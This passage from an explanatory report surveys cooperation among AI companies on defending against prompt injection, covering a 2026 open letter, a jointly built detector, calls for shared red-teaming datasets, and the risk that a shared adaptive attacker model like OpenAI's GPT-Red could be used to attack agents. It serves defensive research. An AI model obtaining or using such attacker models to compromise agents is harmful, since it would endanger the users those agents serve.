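In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter is about AI-enabled cyberattacks in general and contains no specific measures against prompt injection.

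### Shared attacks and joint training

There appears to be no public example of companies pooling their injections to train a defence together. The public competition comes closest to shared attack data, since several developers supported it and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since tested models on its attacks. But they used the attacks separately, and each company trains its own models. Microsoft and NVIDIA built a detector together, but Microsoft trained it and NVIDIA made it faster.

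In its launch announcement, NVIDIA urged companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and red-teaming tools. SAFE's reusable tests could eventually supply some of these. For now, sharing mostly depends on what each company chooses to publish, such as the weights of Meta SecAlign.

A shared collection of prompt injections would be easiest to organise and would help smaller developers most, because they lack the resources to find thousands of attacks themselves. However, the collection would become fixed, and models trained on fixed sets of attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt. Companies could instead share an attacker model that keeps learning, but anyone who obtained a copy could use it to attack every agent it had trained against. OpenAI keeps its attacker model, GPT-Red, for internal use.
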